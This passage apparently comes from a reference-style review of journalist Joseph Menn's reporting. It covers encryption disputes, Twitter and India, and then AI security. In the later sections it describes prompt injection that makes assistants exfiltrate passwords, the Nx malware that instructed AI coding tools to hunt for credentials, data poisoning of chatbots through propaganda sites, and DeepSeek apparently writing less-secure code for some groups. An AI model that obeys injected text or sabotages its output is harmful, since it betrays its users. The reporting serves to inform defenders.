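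Menn's six sources were one current and three former FBI employees, and one current and one former Apple employee. Apple declined to comment. Menn wrote that Reuters could not determine exactly why Apple had dropped the plan, though the headline suggests that the FBI was the reason. The National Interest's *FBI Pushed Apple Not to Allow Backup Encryption* (2020) summarized the story as "Apple caved." Schneier (2020) kept Menn's caveat about Apple's reasons when he quoted the story in *Apple Abandoned Plans for Encrypted iCloud Backup after FBI Complained*.

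The best evidence for that reading is a former Apple employee's remark that he was told "Legal killed it, for reasons you can imagine." The remark is secondhand and doesn't specify the reasons, which could have included the risk that customers who lost their passwords would permanently lose their backups. Four of the six sources had worked for the FBI and may have overestimated the effect of its objections.

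Apple went ahead in 2022, introducing Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that adds end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups (Woollacott, 2025, *UK Orders Apple To Open Up Encrypted Messages Worldwide*).

On February 7, 2025, Menn reported in The Washington Post's *U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users’ encrypted accounts* that British security officials had secretly ordered Apple to give them access to anything its users had uploaded to the cloud. The order covered users worldwide and had no known precedent in a major democracy. He cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who expected Apple to stop offering encrypted storage in Britain.

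British law made the story unusually hard to confirm, and neither Apple nor the British government was likely to correct Menn if he was wrong. Human Rights Watch's *UK Encryption Order Threatens Global Privacy Rights* (2025) says companies are not allowed to acknowledge receiving such an order. Apple did not respond to Reuters' request for comment for *UK orders Apple to give it access to users' encrypted accounts* (2025). The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said it would neither confirm nor deny that any such order existed, according to Mobile News' *UK Government orders Apple to grant access to encrypted accounts*.

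Two weeks later, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud backups and can be made to use them, so the government would not need a secret way in. In the comments on Schneier's *UK Demanded Apple Add a Backdoor to iCloud* (2025), one reader suggested that if the withdrawal satisfied the government, it must already have a way into ordinary iCloud accounts.

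In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Her statement was also the clearest official confirmation that the demand had existed. That October the Financial Times reported a second order, limited to British users' data. At the end of 2025, Apple still had not restored the feature in Britain.

### Zatko's complaint against Twitter

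Peiter Zatko, the Cult of the Dead Cow member known as Mudge, was a different kind of source because he gave his name and made his accusations against Twitter in a formal complaint. Twitter hired him in 2020, after hackers hijacked about 130 verified accounts, and fired him in January 2022. That July he complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. The Post and CNN broke the story on August 23. Menn wrote the Post's article with Elizabeth Dwoskin and Cat Zakrzewski.

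Menn had written favorably about Zatko in his 2019 book, so it helps that the article was based on a document and had two other authors. According to The Washington Post, Zatko accused Twitter executives of deceiving regulators and the company's board about "extreme, egregious deficiencies" in its defenses against hackers. He also said Twitter made little effort to fight spam. One of his most serious charges was that Twitter had broken a 2011 settlement with the FTC. The Trusted Professional's *Twitter’s Former Security Chief Files Whistleblower Complaint* explains that the settlement barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading consumers about how well it protected their private information.

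Twitter said it had fired Zatko for poor performance, The Desk (2022) reported, and it accused him of pushing a "false narrative." The Columbia Journalism Review described the reply as a set of familiar elements, such as saying documents were taken out of context and discrediting the former employee. Twitter's reply could still be right even if it was formulaic, and a recently fired employee may well have a grudge.

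On September 13, 2022, Zatko testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee. He claimed that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents to secretly monitor how the company responded to political pressure, and that Twitter knew. Twitter denied his allegations. Zatko never publicly named the alleged agent.

### India and the 2024 Pulitzer Prize

Menn returned to that claim on November 8, 2023, in a Post story with Karishma Mehrotra. India had begun requiring social media companies to appoint local compliance officers who could be jailed if the company disobeyed the government. An executive at a research firm told the Post that the firm had advised a client against hiring one candidate, partly because members of Parliament might influence him. The client, which people familiar with the matter identified as Twitter, hired him anyway. His longest previous job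 had been as a political analyst for a politician who was now India's deputy technology minister. This account fits what Zatko described, but it doesn't show that this was the man he meant.

The story was one of seven that made the Post a finalist for the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for International Reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* credits the Post's staff, without naming Menn, for an investigation into how Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his allies used social media to stir up hatred and pressured American technology companies. Menn has a byline on three of the seven stories, and Gerry Shih, who reported from New Delhi, has one on six. Overseas Press Club of America's *Citation Winners* (2024) names Menn, with Shih and three other colleagues, as a runner-up for the club's Hal Boyle Award for the same series.

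In his first story, written with Shih and published on September 26, Menn reported that Facebook had found hundreds of fake accounts praising the Indian army's crackdown in Kashmir. An army unit ran the accounts, and the operation also attacked Kashmiri journalists by name. When Facebook's investigators in the United States wanted to delete the accounts, executives in New Delhi objected that they could go to prison for treason. Facebook removed the network in January 2022, after a year's delay and a ruling from the senior executive Nick Clegg. Contrary to its usual practice, the company did not disclose the removal.

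The evidence was stronger than in most of Menn's earlier scoops. He and Shih interviewed more than 20 current and former employees and saw internal documents. They also had a database of the parallel network on Twitter, where 28 accounts shared the same post within 32 minutes. Facebook did not dispute the employees' account of the internal fight.

The November story drew on more than 50 interviews with technology executives and Indian officials, some of whom described private meetings in which officials told American companies what to take down. Menn and Mehrotra also had figures from India's Parliament showing that annual takedown requests rose from 471 in 2014 to 6,775 in 2022. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy technology minister, was open about the pressure, saying, "You don't like the law? Don't operate in India."

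The third story, written with Shih and published on December 27, was about Apple again. In October 2023 the company had warned Indian journalists and opposition politicians that state-sponsored hackers might be targeting their iPhones. Three people told the Post that senior officials then pressed Apple to soften the political impact of the warnings. Apple's India office put out a statement stressing that such warnings could be mistaken, but a security expert the company sent to New Delhi stood by the October warnings. India's technology ministry said Apple was cooperating fully with its investigation.

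Amnesty International examined the phone of one of the journalists, Anand Mangnale, and found Pegasus, spyware that can read encrypted messages and use a phone's camera and microphone. Someone had installed it within hours of his colleagues asking Gautam Adani, a businessman allied with Modi, to comment on an investigation. Adani's company denied any involvement. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, says it sells only to governments. The Indian government has never confirmed or denied using spyware.

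## Reporting on AI security

AI security covers the use of AI to attack or defend computers, attacks on AI systems, and flaws in what those systems produce. Menn was at Reuters when he first wrote about AI that attacks computers, in 2018. By 2025 he was at the Washington Post, which ran stories on all three subjects that year.

Menn's stories suggest that he came to cover AI through people and places he already reported on. IBM researchers showed AI-assisted malware at Black Hat, an annual security conference. DARPA, where Peiter Zatko once worked, announced the finalists of its AI contest at Def Con. The Cult of the Dead Cow had released Back Orifice at an earlier Def Con.

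Menn's byline is on the IBM and DARPA stories and on a September 2025 story about hackers hijacking their victims' AI. Two other Post stories from 2025, on Russian propaganda and on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, circulate in copies that name no author. He probably wrote both, since they fit his beat and the DeepSeek story cites Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, whom Menn also quoted that month.

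### IBM's malware and DARPA's contest

In *New genre of artificial intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*, Menn (2018) reported on August 8, 2018, that an IBM team had used machine learning to build hacking programs that could slip past top-tier defenses. Common defenses look for danger signs in a program's code, while the best ones monitor what it does. The new programs could stay dormant until they reached a very specific target, according to Carrier Management (2018), which reprinted the story. While dormant, they would give behavior-based defenses little to detect.

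Menn wrote that the nightmare scenario for computer security "may already have arrived," which was strong language for a laboratory demonstration. eWeek's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat* reported that IBM wanted to help organizations think about such attacks, not to promote fear of AI. The AI attacks that Menn reported seven years later looked quite different, because the criminals relied on language models that other people had built.

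Menn (2024) covered the defensive use of AI in *Hackers race to win millions in contest to thwart cyberattacks with AI*. DARPA wanted programs that could find and fix flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone may read and reuse such software, and it runs everything from websites to power stations, but too few skilled engineers test it. Poorly maintained open-source code was behind the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which cost the company more than $1 billion. According to Slashdot's *Why DARPA is Funding an AI-Powered Bug-Spotting Challenge*, Brian Behlendorf, who helped develop the Apache web server, told the Post that open source is "free as in puppy," meaning that someone has to look after it.

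Each team's system had to find a flaw, prove that it was real and write a patch. Without that proof, false reports could overwhelm the volunteers who maintain much of this code.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the organizers planted 63 flaws in real software for the final. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37%. Each task cost about $152 on average.

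Planted flaws are an imperfect test, because the people who plant them may pick kinds that programs find easily. But the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for those. The teams continued the work after the contest, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

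DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. This helps maintainers who could not afford such tools, but attackers can also download them.

### Russian websites written for chatbots

*Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (The Washington Post, April 2025) described the Pravda network, a propaganda operation with almost no human readers. Its approximately 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The French government agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

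The sites are really meant for crawlers, programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. An AI company may train a chatbot's model on these pages, which makes the model more likely to repeat claims that appear on many of them. The chatbot may also search the web when someone asks a question and base its answer on what it finds. A false story can reach an answer faster through search, because no one has to train a new model first.

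The operation also got links to its stories onto Wikipedia, which many AI companies treat as especially reliable. Check First, a Finnish company, found nearly 2,000 such links on pages in 44 languages. The American Sunlight Project calls the whole technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, said in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

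NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, tested whether it worked. Its staff gave each of ten chatbots three prompts about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread. The prompts were a neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about a third of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48%, and gave no useful answer in the rest.

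A month before the Post's story, NewsGuard had shared its results with Axios for *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Post added its own, less formal tests, in which reporters asked chatbots whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, as a staged video appeared to show. Microsoft's Copilot said yes, there were reports of such a video, and added that some viewers doubted it. ChatGPT correctly called it Russian disinformation.

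Microsoft declined an interview but said its staff and software look for misuse of Copilot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity did not respond to interview requests. A former White House expert told the Post that officials' talks with AI companies about the problem had "really dried up" because of fears that people would mistake them for censorship.

### A third or a twentieth?

In October 2025 the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review published *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh, Voronovici et al., 2025), a study that found far less to worry about. The researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts on a single day in April, running the prompts from both Manchester and Bern. They used four separate instances of each chatbot in each city because a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary.

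| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three versions each) | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found that chatbots cited the network at fairly similar rates, although two of NewsGuard's ten chatbots never cite sources. The studies differ much more on how often the chatbots endorsed the claims.

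Part of that difference comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a warning. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts and used some designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards.

That complaint is fair. NewsGuard's total works out at 151 bad answers, and 150 of its 450 prompts were deliberate attempts to produce misinformation. NewsGuard did not publish results for each type of prompt, so readers can't tell how often someone asking in good faith would get a false answer. But when it asked plainly whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact.

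Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids," subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only the propaganda. They argue that if the Russian operation had broadly corrupted the chatbots, links to its network should also have appeared in answers about well-known false claims. All 34 answers that linked to the network were responses to narrow questions. But only three of the 13 prompts were about well-known claims, so this comparison is based on 96 answers. The links also show only what a chatbot found by searching, and it might repeat a false claim learned in training without linking to a source.

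The two explanations also differ less than they appear to. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot whom Russian state media reported killed in Ukraine. Hansen never existed, so honest news sites had no reason to write about him before the lie appeared, and the propagandists created both the void and the material that filled it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't seem to target voids, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them anyway.

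The Post had already reported much of this. In April it wrote that chatbots are more likely to return falsehoods when a question is narrow, because little truthful information competes with the propaganda. The Harvard study is a good reason not to quote NewsGuard's figure as the chance that an ordinary user will be misled, but it does not weaken the Post's account of how the sites reach chatbots.

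### Turning a victim's AI against its owner

A fake news story can lead a chatbot to give a bad answer. Hostile text can do more damage if the chatbot can also open files and send messages. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant may read. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

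*How hackers are turning their victims' AI against them* (Menn, 2025) describes several cases. A demonstration at Black Hat showed that hidden instructions in documents could make a chatbot find passwords and send them out of the network when a user asked for a summary. In another case, a client hired Dave Brauchler of the security company NCC Group to test its defenses. He tricked the client's AI coding assistant into handing over databases and code, and told Menn, "We have never been this foolish with security."

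Criminals had tried something similar that August. They published doctored versions of software connected with Nx, a popular tool for managing code, and hundreds of thousands of users downloaded them. The malicious code searched for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, as such code often does, but it also instructed any AI coding tools on the victim's computer to search for them. More than 1,000 machines sent information back.

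Menn opened the story by saying criminals had learned to turn people's AI programs against them "to devastating effect." The Nx attack is the only real crime of that kind in the story, and Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told Menn it was the first he knew of. The other hijackings were demonstrations or tests by security companies, which have products and services to sell. They were still useful warnings, and Menn named the people who gave them, so readers could weigh those interests, which they could not do with most of his anonymous sources on surveillance.

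Menn also reported on a ransomware campaign that Anthropic had found. The attacker, who did not have to be a very good programmer, used AI to find vulnerable systems, break in, assess the stolen data and suggest how much ransom to demand.

### Did DeepSeek write worse code for China's enemies?

Many programmers now use AI to write code, and some studies suggest that AI introduces security flaws more often than people do. On September 16, 2025, the Post reported that the risk with DeepSeek might depend on who the code was for. CrowdStrike had sent DeepSeek nearly identical requests for programs, changing the stated purpose and the group or region that would use them. CrowdStrike gave the results exclusively to the Post, according to OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors*.

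The riskiest requests were for programs to run industrial control systems, which operate machinery in places such as factories. DeepSeek's answers contained flaws 22.8% of the time, or 42.1% if the request said the Islamic State would run the system, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% of those for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

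The Islamic State result is the most dramatic, but it is weak evidence about Chinese politics because nearly every government opposes the group and Western models won't help it either. The Falun Gong refusals are better evidence because Western models fulfilled those requests.

DeepSeek did not reply to the Post. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the newspaper that people had worried about politically motivated flaws "largely without evidence," according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

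CrowdStrike published its paper, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), two months after the Post's story, so readers could not check the method at the time. The company tested the DeepSeek-R1 model on 50 coding tasks, combining them with 121 descriptions of who wanted the code and sending each combination five times. It reported that 19% of the answers had vulnerabilities when the request included no such description. When the code was described as being for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities, which the company called an increase of almost 50%.

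That increase looks smaller beside the Post's figures. If code for control systems was already flawed 22.8% of the time with no mention of Tibet, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 percentage points. CrowdStrike's design gives 250 answers for each description. If both figures come from the same tests, 68 answers were flawed with Tibet mentioned and 57 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

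CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and they may well be real. But another language model did the scoring, and when a person checked 85 of its scores, about 91% were correct. That is decent, but it leaves room for error when the differences are a few percentage points.

The Post offered three possible explanations. DeepSeek might be sabotaging the code on government orders, the model might have learned from worse examples of code from places like Tibet, or it might have inferred on its own that a rebellious region should get bad code.

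CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Communist Party values taught it to connect words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this also affected its code, but it admits that it lacks the information to settle the question. Researchers have seen similar side effects elsewhere and call them emergent misalignment. Lawfare explains that training a model to behave a certain way on one narrow subject can make it behave badly on others.

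A Slashdot reader offered a simpler explanation, that any irrelevant detail might distract the model and make its code worse. CrowdStrike's tests partly address this because they also included harmless details, such as a retail company or a US location. Tom's Hardware reported that the code for American projects was the safest, which is hard to explain by distraction alone.

The refusals are easier to interpret than the insecure code. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CrowdStrike found cases where it wrote out a plan for a full response for Falun Gong and then refused to help. The researchers were running the model themselves, without the filters that DeepSeek may add to its app, so the refusal must have come from the model. A programmer can see a refusal and go elsewhere, but insecure code can look fine. The finding about insecure code has weaker evidence, but it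 would matter more if it held up.

### AI hacking in 2026

The Post laid Menn off before the main AI hacking events of 2026. He discussed the subject that year in his interview with Commvault, whose data-protection business benefits when customers worry about attacks. According to the interview's summary, he separates real concerns from hype on topics such as AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaping the limits people set for them. The summary does not list the concerns he considers real.

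By late 2026, criminals were using AI to do much of the work in real attacks. In May, Google said it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown vulnerability (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’*, Associated Press). In October, Townhall reported that a Chinese hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites with little effort (Charles, 2026, *This Hacker Let His Rogue AI Program Do All the Work*). Defenders have better tools too, including the systems from DARPA's contest. Security experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that familiar security measures can largely control the threat from AI agents. They may be right, but only for organizations that use those measures, and many were neglecting them long before AI.
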